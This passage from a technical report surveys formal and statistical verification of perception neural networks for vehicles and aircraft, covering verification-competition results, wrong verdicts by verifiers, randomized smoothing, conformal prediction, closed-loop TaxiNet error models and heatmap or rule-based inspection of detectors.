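These percentages don't measure how robust the networks are. For CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the vision transformers, the benchmark excludes images for which a simple method already gave a proof. For the transformers, it also excludes images for which an attack found an adversarial example.

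The permitted changes are small. For the vision transformers, each input number may change by up to one brightness step out of 255. MetaRoom simulates camera shifts on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations of 0.00025 degrees, much less than a car's camera moves when the car drives over a bump.

The traffic sign networks had to classify nine images correctly under brightness changes of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 steps. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 43 of the 45 properties, so at least seven of the nine images can be misclassified after a one-step change. Yet the three networks classify between 82% and 96% of German test signs correctly.

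The VGG-16 results show that a network's size alone doesn't determine how hard it is to verify. The 18 VGG-16 problems allow changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole image. A smaller permitted change usually leaves fewer units unsettled, so even a very large network can be manageable to verify.

One benchmark close to the pedestrian detector uses a version of the YOLO object detector with a much smaller backbone and images of 52 by 52 pixels. The property to prove is that after any permitted change, at least one box still predicts the same object with sufficient confidence. α,β-CROWN proved this for 61 of 72 problems and found no counterexamples. The detector discussed earlier uses images of 608 by 608 pixels, which gives it about 137 times as many input values.

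An engineer with a hard problem may do better with several verifiers than with only the winner of a verification competition. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* found that the best verifiers complement each other and that none is consistently ahead. In the 2022 competition, for example, two tools with similar overall results each solved many problems that the other could not.

### The 2026 results

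*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the July 2026 competition, in which thirteen tools took part. α,β-CROWN won again and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. The share of CIFAR-100 problems it left unsolved fell from 36% to 20%, although the comparison is rough because the test images may differ from year to year.

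The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It combines most of the techniques described above.

A deliberately simple entry called SuperSimple searches for counterexamples, then tries linear bounds once, without branching. It solved 46% of the problems. On CIFAR-100, it found 33 counterexamples, as many as α,β-CROWN, but it proved no properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. This is partly because of how the designers chose the images. The equal number of counterexamples suggests that α,β-CROWN's extra computation on this benchmark goes mainly into proofs.

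Developers can make proofs easier by training networks to have tight bounds, which is known as certified training. One of the new benchmarks used six such networks. For each, its designer first tried to prove robustness on 10,000 test images, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, the two standard-width networks had the following results:

| Permitted change | Images classified correctly | Correct and proved robust | Timeouts |
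|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps out of 255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 8 steps out of 255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |

Provable robustness to larger changes therefore came with a large loss of accuracy. A wider network for changes of two steps was more accurate, at 85.4%, but the share proved robust fell to 60.3% and timeouts rose to 14.3%. Even if every case that timed out were robust, the share would be 74.6%. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 competition problems based on these six networks. The designer had chosen 36 of the 60 because they took more than 100 seconds or timed out.

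### Wrong verdicts by verifiers

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A reported proof is harder to check because it may rest on millions of calculations in a program that could contain bugs. In the competition, a false proof is usually discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample to the same property.

The competition therefore includes problems with known answers. In 2025, all 50 problems in a benchmark called SoundnessBench had a counterexample that would be hard for common search methods to find. α,β-CROWN, whose developers designed the benchmark, found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT found 30 but incorrectly reported proofs for 12 of the other problems, and a verifier called CORA incorrectly reported proofs for 18 problems.

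The tool SobolBox gave 33 wrong verdicts out of 100 on the puzzle networks, whose answers are also known. It samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs and reports that the property holds if none of these outputs violates it. Its developer describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound, so they are closer to testing than to proof.

Tools still made errors in the 2026 main track. The organisers counted 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for another tool called nnenum, one for α,β-CROWN and none for Vibecheck or PyRAT. These numbers include claimed violations without a valid counterexample, which are less dangerous than false proofs. A newcomer called Agate had 955 errors, which its developer attributes at least partly to a last-minute bug in how the tool wrote out counterexamples.

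Rounding can also cause wrong verdicts. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round results, so the order of operations can change the answer. In the common 32-bit number format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another.

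They therefore scored the 2025 results twice, first strictly and then with a tolerance of one millionth when checking counterexamples. The verifier NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems, and α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29, so their results must have conflicted on at least 19. Under strict scoring neither lost points, and NNV ranked first on the benchmark. With the tolerance, 19 of NNV's proofs counted as wrong and its score fell to zero. NNV also led on the small YOLO detector, with 71 reported proofs, but one of its methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, so an engineer would need to know which method produced each result.

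In 2026, a counterexample's input had to meet the specification exactly. If the output violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the counterexample could not be used against a competitor's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge this is a compromise, because results extremely close to the limit still depend on how a particular machine runs the network.

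Engineers can reduce these risks by requiring a margin. In the first worked example, the output is at most 0.2 and the limit is 0.3, so a rounding error of a millionth would not change the result. The proof should also apply to the version of the network that runs in the car. If engineers compress the network after verifying it, they have to verify it again. The competition's organisers eventually want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check, so users would no longer have to trust the verifier.

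### No formula for a pedestrian

Even a perfect verifier needs a definition of $X$ and $Y$. Engineers can define them for the aircraft networks because the inputs are a few physical quantities, such as distance and speed. They would also like to prove that a pedestrian detector finds the pedestrian in every image that contains one, but nobody can define that set of images in terms of pixel values.

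Many useful properties of ordinary software have exact definitions. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs. One proof shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Proofs of this kind used to take a great deal of work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. AI may also reduce the work of proving properties of neural networks, but a proof that a model detects pedestrians would still need an exact definition of a pedestrian.

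Local robustness avoids the problem by starting from an image that a person has already labelled. If each of the 1.1 million input numbers may change by up to two brightness steps, $X$ contains about $10^{775{,}000}$ images, but all of them show the same woman standing in the same place beside the van. If she takes one step to the left, many pixels change by far more than two brightness steps, and the proof no longer applies.

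Some researchers define $X$ with a second network that generates images. In one competition benchmark, a generator draws a road scene from five numbers, one for the distance to the vehicle ahead and four for the surroundings. The verifier treats the generator and the network that estimates the distance as a single network, and checks that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. This network has only five inputs, and varying them changes the scene in more meaningful ways than adding pixel noise. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved the property for nine of the 21 problems and found counterexamples for the other 12. But the proofs cover only scenes that the generator can draw, and someone still has to show that these resemble what a camera records.

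### Learning the input condition

*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng et al., 2019) proposes learning the missing definition from examples. Cheng and colleagues applied the method to an Audi network that takes camera images and calculates the next point and direction for the car to follow. One property they wanted to prove was that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right.

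They trained a small additional network, an input characteriser, to recognise whether the road bends to the right. People label the training images, but the characteriser doesn't receive the images themselves. Its inputs are the values $v$ that the Audi network has calculated in a layer close to its output. The verifier then needs to analyse only the characteriser $c$ and the remaining layers $g$ of the Audi network. With $B$ for the set of unwanted steering outputs, the property is

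$$g(v) \notin B \quad \text{for every } v \in S \text{ with } c(v) = 1 .$$

This avoids analysing millions of units, but the result depends on the choice of $S$, the set of values that $v$ can take. Bounds calculated from all possible pixel values are safe but too broad, and lead to counterexamples that experts reject as unrealistic, such as images without texture. Cheng and colleagues therefore record the lowest and highest value of each unit over the training images, and sometimes the differences between neighbouring units.

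These differences can matter a lot. Suppose the steering output is $v_1 - v_2$, and both values range from 0 to 1 in training but never differ by more than 0.3. The separate ranges alone allow an output as high as 1, while the recorded difference limits it to 0.3.

A new image can produce values outside $S$, where the proof doesn't apply. The car needs a monitor that checks the values while the car is driving and warns when they leave $S$. A warning can also indicate that the training data were incomplete or that the car has left its operating domain.

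Using data from a section of the German A9 motorway, Cheng and colleagues proved under these conditions that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. They couldn't prove that it never suggests driving straight ahead on such a road, and they suspect the network itself is the reason.

The proof also assumes that the characteriser is right about every image, including images nobody has collected. If it fails to recognise a bend, the proof leaves that image out, and the monitor may not detect the error because the values can still lie within $S$. If a fifth of all images show a bend to the right and the characteriser misses 2% of them, then 0.4% of all images show a bend that the proof does not cover. Cheng and colleagues accept that an imperfect characteriser supports only a statistical guarantee, and engineers would have to estimate its error rate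 by testing. The method is therefore semi-formal by the definition used here, even though the solver's calculation is exact.

For some conditions, the characteriser doesn't work. When Cheng and colleagues trained one to recognise vehicles in neighbouring lanes, it did little better than random guessing. Their explanation is that the layers close to the output discard information that is irrelevant to the network's task.

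This is a serious problem for pedestrian detection. An engineer could train a characteriser to recognise "a pedestrian is present" and try to prove that the detector always draws a box in such images. But if the earlier layers have lost the information about the woman in the dark coat, neither the characteriser nor the later layers can detect her. The characteriser then classifies the image as having no pedestrian, so the proof leaves out the image on which the detector fails. Engineers could base the characteriser on an earlier layer, which retains more information, but the verifier would then have to analyse more of the network.

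## Statistical guarantees and models of perception error

In the Audi study, a solver's exact result depended on an input characteriser whose error rate engineers could only estimate by testing. Other methods deliberately combine a theorem with samples. Most of them only run the network and don't analyse its units, so they also work for very large networks.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, make a classifier provably stable by adding noise to its input. Let $f$ be any classifier. The method adds random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every input number of an image $x$, runs $f$ on the result, and repeats this many times. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ is most likely to give:

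$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Suppose the most likely class has a probability of at least $p_A$, and every other class has a probability of at most $p_B$. Then $g$ gives the same answer for every image closer to $x$ than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the input numbers. Each input number lies between 0 and 1.

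If $\sigma = 0.5$, the top class has a probability of at least 0.99, and all other classes together have a probability of at most 0.01, then the radius is $0.25 \times (2.326 + 2.326)$, or about 1.16.

The proof relies on the fact that moving the image by a distance $d$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. In the worst case, all the copies that $f$ classifies differently lie in the direction of the move, and the share of the top class falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d/\sigma)$. In this example, that share is 63% for a move of 1.0, which is still a majority, and 50% for a move of 1.16. Cohen and colleagues also prove that these probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

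Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it. The experiments used 100 noisy copies of each image to identify the likely top class and another 100,000 to compute a lower bound on its probability. The chance of reporting too large a radius was at most 0.1% for each image. If the network assigns all 100,000 copies to the same class, the zero-failure bound gives $p_A \ge 0.001^{1/100{,}000} \approx 0.99993$, which limits the radius to about 1.9 for $\sigma = 0.5$. Ten times as many copies would raise this limit only to 2.2.

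### What the radius means for an image

A change with an L2 size of 1.0 could alter one pixel by 255 brightness steps, ten pixels by 80, 100 pixels by 25 or 1,000 pixels by 8. A 608 by 608 image has 1.1 million input numbers, and a change spread evenly over them can alter each by only 0.28 of a step within a radius of 1.16. The attack described earlier shifts every input by one step, which gives it an L2 size of about 4.1, far outside the radius. The guarantee is therefore more useful against changes to a few pixels than against fog, which changes nearly all of them.

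Certifying larger radii also lowers accuracy, because the base classifier has to recognise objects in noisier images. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a smoothed classifier with $\sigma = 0.25$ classified 67% of images correctly, and 49% correctly with a radius of at least 0.5. With $\sigma = 1$, it classified 44% correctly, and only 12% correctly with a radius of at least 3.

The guaranteed radius applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network, which a car would usually run once per frame. To get the guarantee, the car has to run the network on many noisy copies of each frame. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds on the hardware of the time, during which a camera records four or five frames. The classifier also abstains when the vote is too close, which happened for 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can provoke abstentions, so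 engineers would need a safe response to them. They would also have to turn the detector's boxes into a fixed set of answers, such as whether any box overlaps a given part of the image.

This guarantee requires the noise to have the stated distribution, but it holds wherever the images come from, so a radius calculated for a snowy street is as valid as one for a sunny street. However, the theorem guarantees only that the output is stable. If the network misses the woman beside the van in most noisy copies of a snowy image, the smoothed version misses her too, and may do so throughout a large radius.

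### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a margin of error to a network's output and guarantees how often that margin will be large enough. Suppose the planning software needs an area that contains the whole pedestrian, but the detector's boxes are often slightly off. Engineers take $n$ labelled pedestrians that were not used in training. For each one, they record a score $s$, which is how many pixels the predicted box must grow on every side to contain the true box. A missed pedestrian gets an infinite score.

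For a permitted failure rate $\alpha$, the threshold $q$ is the $k$-th smallest of these calibration scores, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil .$$

The car then enlarges every box by $q$ pixels. For a new pedestrian, the guarantee is

$$P(s_{\text{new}} \le q) \ge 1 - \alpha .$$

With 999 pedestrians and a permitted failure rate of 1%, $k$ is 990. If the 990th smallest score is 14 pixels, boxes enlarged by 14 pixels on every side will contain at least 99% of new pedestrians on average.

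The proof assumes only that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of their scores is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990, in which case it cannot exceed $q$. Independent cases from the same operating domain are exchangeable, but the assumption generally fails when the calibration cases are neighbouring frames from a few old videos and the new case is a frame from a new street.

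The proof does not require a good detector. If the detector misses ten or more of the 999 people, the threshold becomes infinite, and the guarantee still holds but is useless.

The 99% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new pedestrians. About one calibration set in 20 will produce a threshold that covers fewer than 98.4% of new cases. The 99% is also an average over scenes. If 5% of encounters happen at night, a threshold could cover 99.9% of pedestrians by day and only 82% at night and still reach 99% overall. If the car then moves to a route where 30% of encounters happen at night, coverage drops to about 94.5%, and engineers cannot detect the drop from the original calculation. They can calibrate separately for day and night if they have enough data for each and a reliable way to tell them apart.

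Kaulen and colleagues report that the verifier NNV gets its probabilistic guarantees from a method based on conformal prediction, which scales better to large networks and inputs than NNV's exact analysis. If the test cases are random variations of a single image, engineers control the sampling and can make the cases exchangeable, but the guarantee then applies only to random variations. Even a guarantee for 99.99% of them doesn't rule out a successful attack, because a coordinated change can move a score far more than random changes of the same size.

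### Replacing TaxiNet with a table of its errors

Neither guarantee establishes that a vehicle is safe. A controller may correct one wrong estimate when the next image arrives, but several in a row may cause a crash. Engineers therefore also analyse the closed loop, in which perception affects the vehicle's movement and that movement affects what the camera records next.

Exact tools for verifying closed loops usually leave perception out. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which four tools worked on 12 closed-loop benchmarks. The networks in these benchmarks are controllers that receive the state of the vehicle or machine as numbers. In the cruise control benchmark, for example, a small network receives the exact distance to the car ahead, which a real car would have to estimate with its sensors.

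TaxiNet is a perception network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. It takes a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels and estimates the plane's distance from the centre line and the angle between the plane's heading and the line. A controller uses both estimates to steer. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the line, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

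Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, removed the camera and the network from the analysis and put a table of error probabilities in their place. They divided position into five ranges and heading into three, ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images, and counted how often it reported each range. The results for heading were:

| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
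|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

These probabilities, the controller's rules and a simple model of the plane's movement together form a Markov chain, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state. A program called a probabilistic model checker then calculates the probability that the plane ever violates a limit. This takes less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps, and the time doesn't depend on the size of the network.

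The first two steps can be calculated by hand. When the plane is on the line and heading straight, the published probabilities give a 27% chance that the controller turns right, mostly because TaxiNet wrongly estimates that the plane is heading left. The plane is then to the right of the line and heading right. From there, the controller has a 3.7% chance of turning right again, which takes the plane past the 35-degree limit. The chance of both turns is about 1%. These figures come from a very coarse model, in which one command moves the plane into the next range, so they aren't estimates for a real aircraft.

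Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a guard that checks the values of units in three of TaxiNet's later layers for patterns associated with large errors. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it aborts after a set number of failures in a row. The guard accepted 82.1% of the images, and heading accuracy rose from 70% to 76% on those it accepted. The calculated probability of violating a limit fell, and the probability of aborting was very small.

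The analysis assumes that the images are a representative, independent sample and that conditions never change. The Markov chain also treats errors at successive steps as independent given the plane's state. With a limit of ten failed checks, the chance of aborting on any ten successive images would be $0.179^{10}$, or about three in 100 million, if failures were independent. But if low sun causes one image to fail, it will probably affect the next nine too. Wrong estimates can persist in the same way. If a dangerous error has a 10% chance at each step, the chance of two in a row is 1% if the errors are independent, but close to 10% if the cause usually lasts.

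### Bright and dark taxiways

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) showed how much changing conditions matter by dividing the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. They built a separate error table for each group and analysed two consecutive periods of 20 steps. The plane had at least a 90% probability of starting on the line and heading straight.

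| Lighting in the two periods | Worst-case probability of violating a limit |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% |

A single table overstates the danger in bright light about tenfold and greatly understates it in the dark. It also treats the lighting at each step as independent of the step before, although darkness normally lasts from one step to the next.

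Watson and colleagues also derive a bound for periods in an unknown order. Suppose engineers can define a set of acceptable starting conditions such that, in any lighting, a plane that starts a period within the set violates a limit with probability at most $\varepsilon$, and otherwise ends the period within the set. Then the probability of a violation over $k$ periods is at most

$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^k .$$

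For example, ten periods with a 1% bound each give a total of at most 9.6%. This result holds even if the lighting changes unpredictably between periods, provided that experts have listed every condition and have representative images of each. A wet taxiway with reflections would need its own error table.

### Deriving requirements for perception

Engineers can also work out how accurate perception needs to be. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) analysed TaxiNet's controller and the plane's movement without the perception network. They first checked that the plane stays safe if every estimate is correct, which rules out faults in the controller. They then allowed the estimates to be arbitrarily wrong and used an algorithm to trace every safety violation back to the sequences of estimates that made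 it possible. Removing those sequences leaves the weakest assumption, which is the least restrictive requirement on perception that keeps the plane safe.

The result is small compared with the system it describes. With three ranges for position and three for heading, the controller and the plane have 99 states, while a version of the assumption based only on the network's outputs has 7. With 101 ranges for position, the controller and the plane have 92,709 states and the assumption has 301. That calculation took 82 seconds.

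The method also produces separate requirements for individual images. Suppose the plane is at least 2.7 metres to the right of the line and heading more than about 11.7 degrees to the right. The requirement allows the network to report this correctly, but also to report that the plane is near the line and heading right, or far to the right and heading straight. The controller turns left in all three cases. If errors in position and heading are independent, TaxiNet's published error probabilities imply that it reports both correctly in only 31% of such images but meets the requirement in 74%.

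This supplies part of the specification that perception networks lack, without defining a taxiway in terms of pixels. It works because the controller and the aircraft's movement have exact models. Tests on labelled images are still needed to check whether the network meets the requirement.

The 7-state version can also serve as a monitor while the plane is moving, because it doesn't need the true position. For example, after a right turn from the centre line, it accepts only estimates that make the controller turn left. If the network produces any other estimate, the system aborts. In the model, this keeps the plane safe however wrong the network's estimates are, so a change in lighting cannot invalidate the guarantee.

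The guarantee relies on a known starting position and an exact model of the vehicle's movement. If a gust of wind pushes the plane sideways, the monitor may accept a dangerous estimate. Aborting must also be safe, which is easier to arrange for a taxiing plane than for a car on a motorway. The probability of an abort approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, but it rises more slowly with a more accurate network, so poor perception makes the system less useful.

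### Intervals in place of single probabilities

The probabilities in an error table are estimated from a finite sample, and small errors in these estimates can make a system look safer than it is. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives the model checker a range for each probability. Its example is a car that approaches a stationary obstacle and must stop more than 5 metres away. The car brakes only when its detector reports the obstacle.

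One method divides the distance to the obstacle into bands and counts detections in each. It then calculates an exact confidence interval for each band, at a level high enough that the intervals all hold at once with the required confidence. With ten bands and 95% confidence overall, each interval needs 99.5%. These intervals cover only the average detection rate in each band, and the rate may differ between the band's near and far ends. The method therefore fits a smooth curve to all the data and widens each interval in both directions by the amount the curve changes within the band.

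In a test with an artificial detector, the true detection rate was 62% at 30 metres and 38% at 40 metres. If the detector succeeded on 500 of 1,000 images taken between these distances, the 99.5% confidence interval would run from about 46% to 54%, which excludes the true rates at both 30 and 40 metres. Widening the interval by 24 percentage points on each side gives a range from about 21% to 79%. Narrower distance bands need less widening, but each contains fewer images, so its confidence interval is wider.

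The model checker searches for the most dangerous combination of probabilities within these ranges. In the artificial test, the resulting range for the car's safety contained the measured value at every band width tried. Without the extra widening, the range contained the measured value only for very narrow bands. The method also gave conservative results with the detector YOLO11 in a driving simulator.

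The theorem behind the method assumes that the fitted curve changes at least as much within each band as the true detection rate does. The artificial test was favourable because its detection rates followed exactly the type of curve that the method fits. A real detector's detection rate might have a narrow dip at one distance that a smooth curve misses. The intervals also apply only to the conditions in the data, however many images engineers collect.

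### Checking an error model against new data

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, add a check for a new environment. They first use the original data to build intervals for the perception model's error probabilities, and calculate a minimum probability of safe behaviour for any system whose error probabilities lie within them. They then collect labelled data in the new environment and calculate the probability that the new error probabilities lie within the original intervals. They can then conclude, for example, with 95% confidence that the system behaves safely with a probability of at least 99%.

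For a single band, suppose the original interval for the detection rate is 90% to 96%, and the calculation starts by treating all detection rates as equally likely, as theirs does:

| Detections in the new environment | Probability that the new rate lies in the interval |
|---|---|
| 93 of 100 | 75% |
| 930 of 1,000 | over 99% |
| 80 of 100 | under 1% |

The first row shows that a small sample leaves considerable doubt even when its result matches the old data. A low probability doesn't necessarily mean the detector is unsafe, because a detection rate of 99% also falls outside the interval.

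Peper and colleagues tested the method on an artificial navigation task and on a simulated car that must gain momentum to climb a hill, with a network estimating the car's position from images. The check reliably distinguished the original environment from altered ones. Both tasks are much simpler than driving on a street, and the check applies only to the environment that supplied the new data, so engineers have to collect more data if conditions change again.

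Engineers must also combine the results for all the states into one number. The theorem covers the most cautious choice, the lowest confidence of any state. Peper and colleagues use the median instead, because states with little data would otherwise make the result uselessly low. But nearly half the states can then have a lower confidence than the reported figure. A car is rarely about to hit someone, so the states that matter most for safety may be among those with the least data.

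## Inspection through heatmaps and substitute models

An error table can show that a detector misses more people in the dark, but not whether it detects them by their heads and legs or by the traffic lights above them. To judge which image features the detector uses, reviewers mostly rely on two kinds of proxy: heatmaps, and substitute models that imitate the network with rules or a small formula.

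### Slopes, relevance and covering

Suppose a detector's score depends on only two numbers between 0 and 1, the visibility of a woman's head $h$ and of her legs $l$:

$$s = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - h - l)$$

The score is 1 if either is fully visible and 0 if both are hidden.

The quickest kind of heatmap uses gradients, the slopes of the score with respect to each input. If the head and legs are both fully visible, both slopes are zero, because making either one slightly fainter still leaves the score at 1. The heatmap is therefore blank, even though the score depends only on the head and legs.

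Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the slopes along a straight path from a neutral baseline image $x'$, often a black one, to the real image $x$. Kwiatkowska and Zhang, in *When to Trust AI*, a 2023 overview of methods for certifying neural networks, define the attribution of input $i$ as

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

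Each slope is 1 for the first half of the path from "nothing visible" to "everything visible" and 0 for the second half. The head and the legs therefore get 0.5 each, which adds up to the full score. A baseline other than "nothing visible" can give a different heatmap.

Another family of methods starts with the score and passes it back through the layers as "relevance". In layer-wise relevance propagation, each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a box scores 0.62 and three units contributed 60%, 30% and 10% of the sum behind it, they receive 0.372, 0.186 and 0.062. The method repeats this division layer by layer down to the pixels. Versions of the method differ in how they treat negative contributions, so they can produce different heatmaps for the same output.

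The remaining approach is to cover parts of the image and see how the score changes. Covering one part at a time fails in the example, because the score stays at 1 when only the head or only the legs are covered. Covering random combinations of parts works better. If each part has a 50% chance of being covered, the average score is 1 when the head is visible and 0.5 when it isn't, and the same holds for the legs. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) applies this idea to image classifiers, using only the network's inputs and outputs.

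### D-RISE for object detectors

A classifier gives one score per class, but a detector produces many candidate boxes. Covering part of the image can move a box as well as lower its score. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024), a comparison of four covering methods, notes that RISE can be adapted to detectors but that it doesn't explain where a box is placed. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues solved this problem with a method called D-RISE in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020).

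The user chooses a target box, such as the one around the woman beside the van. D-RISE generates random masks, usually 5,000, from a grid of 16 by 16 cells in which each cell has a 50% chance of staying visible. It runs the detector on each masked image and compares every candidate box with the target:

$$\text{similarity} = \mathrm{IoU} \times \text{class similarity} \times \text{objectness}$$

Class similarity compares the two boxes' class probabilities, and objectness is the detector's estimate of how likely a box is to contain any object. The similarity is the product of the three values, so one low value is enough to make it low. Suppose a mask leaves the woman mostly visible and the best candidate has values of 0.8, 0.95 and 0.7, which gives a similarity of 0.53. If another mask hides her head and the values fall to 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3, the similarity is 0.16. The heatmap is the sum of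 all the masks, each multiplied by the similarity of its best candidate, so areas that were visible when the detector did well end up bright.

The target box doesn't have to be one the detector produced. If the woman's box scored only 0.41 and the final step discarded it, a tester can draw a box around her and ask which areas helped or hindered her detection. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that gradient methods can't do this, because there is no output to start from. D-RISE can also separate a correct box from a false alarm in the same image. *Towards Trust of Explainable AI in Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2023) applied it to a detector that had drawn two boxes on a scan with one nodule, and D-RISE was the only method tested that gave each box its own map.

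On a graphics processor of the time, D-RISE took about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for another detector, Faster R-CNN. Processing 30,000 images with YOLOv3 would take 24 days on one such processor, and a reviewer who spent ten seconds on each heatmap would need 83 hours. A more basic problem is that the masked images look like nothing in the training data, so the detector may be reacting to the dark patches as well as to the missing content.

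### Rules and trees that imitate the network

Some substitute models approximate the network's behavior only around a single image. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, divides the image into patches, hides random combinations of them and fits a linear formula that predicts the network's score from which patches are visible. Its successor, Anchors, searches for a rule of the form "if these patches are visible, the output almost always stays the same".

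Other substitutes imitate the network on all inputs. A decision tree might check whether the image contains a head, then whether there are legs below it. Since the network receives only pixels, someone has to supply features such as "head", often by reading them from the network's internal state with concept probes. Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021) did this for networks that classify generated pictures of faces in *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*. They then used an algorithm to search for logical rules, including spatial ones such as "the nose is above the mouth", that reproduced the networks' classifications.

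Rules can express things that a heatmap can't. A heatmap may highlight the eyes, nose and mouth in both a normal face and a scrambled one, without showing whether their arrangement mattered. In Schwalbe's pedestrian example, an inspection might reveal that a detector recognises body parts but ignores how many there are, and so draws one box around two people even though four legs can't belong to one person.

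The rules also have to be short enough to read. A decision tree with 20 levels of yes-or-no questions can have about a million endpoints, and a reviewer could not check those any more than they could check the network's weights.

### How 95% fidelity can hide every miss

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the substitute $g$ gives the same answer as the network $f$:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\,\big|\{\,i : g(x_i) = f(x_i)\,\}\big|$$

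Fidelity is narrower than faithfulness, because it measures only agreement between outputs. Take 10,000 sections of street images, 1,000 of which contain a pedestrian. The network finds everyone in plain view and gives no false alarms, but misses half of the people who are partly behind a vehicle. The substitute answers "pedestrian" for all the half-hidden people:

| Image sections | Number | Network answers "pedestrian" | Substitute agrees with network |
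|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in plain view | 900 | 900 | 860 |
| Pedestrian partly behind a vehicle | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| No pedestrian | 9,000 | 0 | 8,590 |
| Total | 10,000 | 950 | 9,500 |

The substitute has 95% fidelity, yet it disagrees with the network on all 50 misses. A reviewer who reads its rules will conclude that the detector handles half-hidden pedestrians. In this sample, a substitute that always answered "no pedestrian" would agree with the network 90.5% of the time.

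Engineers can measure fidelity separately on the network's errors, but this takes many errors. By the $3/n$ rule, they need about 300 misses, all reproduced by the substitute, to show with 95% confidence that it reproduces at least 99% of misses. If the detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000, finding 300 misses by random sampling takes about three million encounters. Rabold and colleagues used a less demanding remedy by choosing training examples close to the network's decision boundary, where a small change in the input can change its answer. This should make the substitute more accurate where errors are likely, though confident errors can lie far from the boundary.

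Even perfect fidelity doesn't establish that a substitute model and the network decide for the same reasons. If every pedestrian in the data stands beneath a traffic light and nobody else does, a tree that detects heads will agree completely with a network that detects traffic lights. Schwalbe reports high fidelity for the face rules but cautions that substitute models may not be faithful enough for strong evidence about complex properties. The example above supports this caution, because developers would normally quote an average, whereas a safety case depends on the exceptions.

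### Horses, snow and X-ray markers

Inspection has nevertheless found serious faults that ordinary test scores did not reveal. Researchers call them "Clever Hans" cases, after a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

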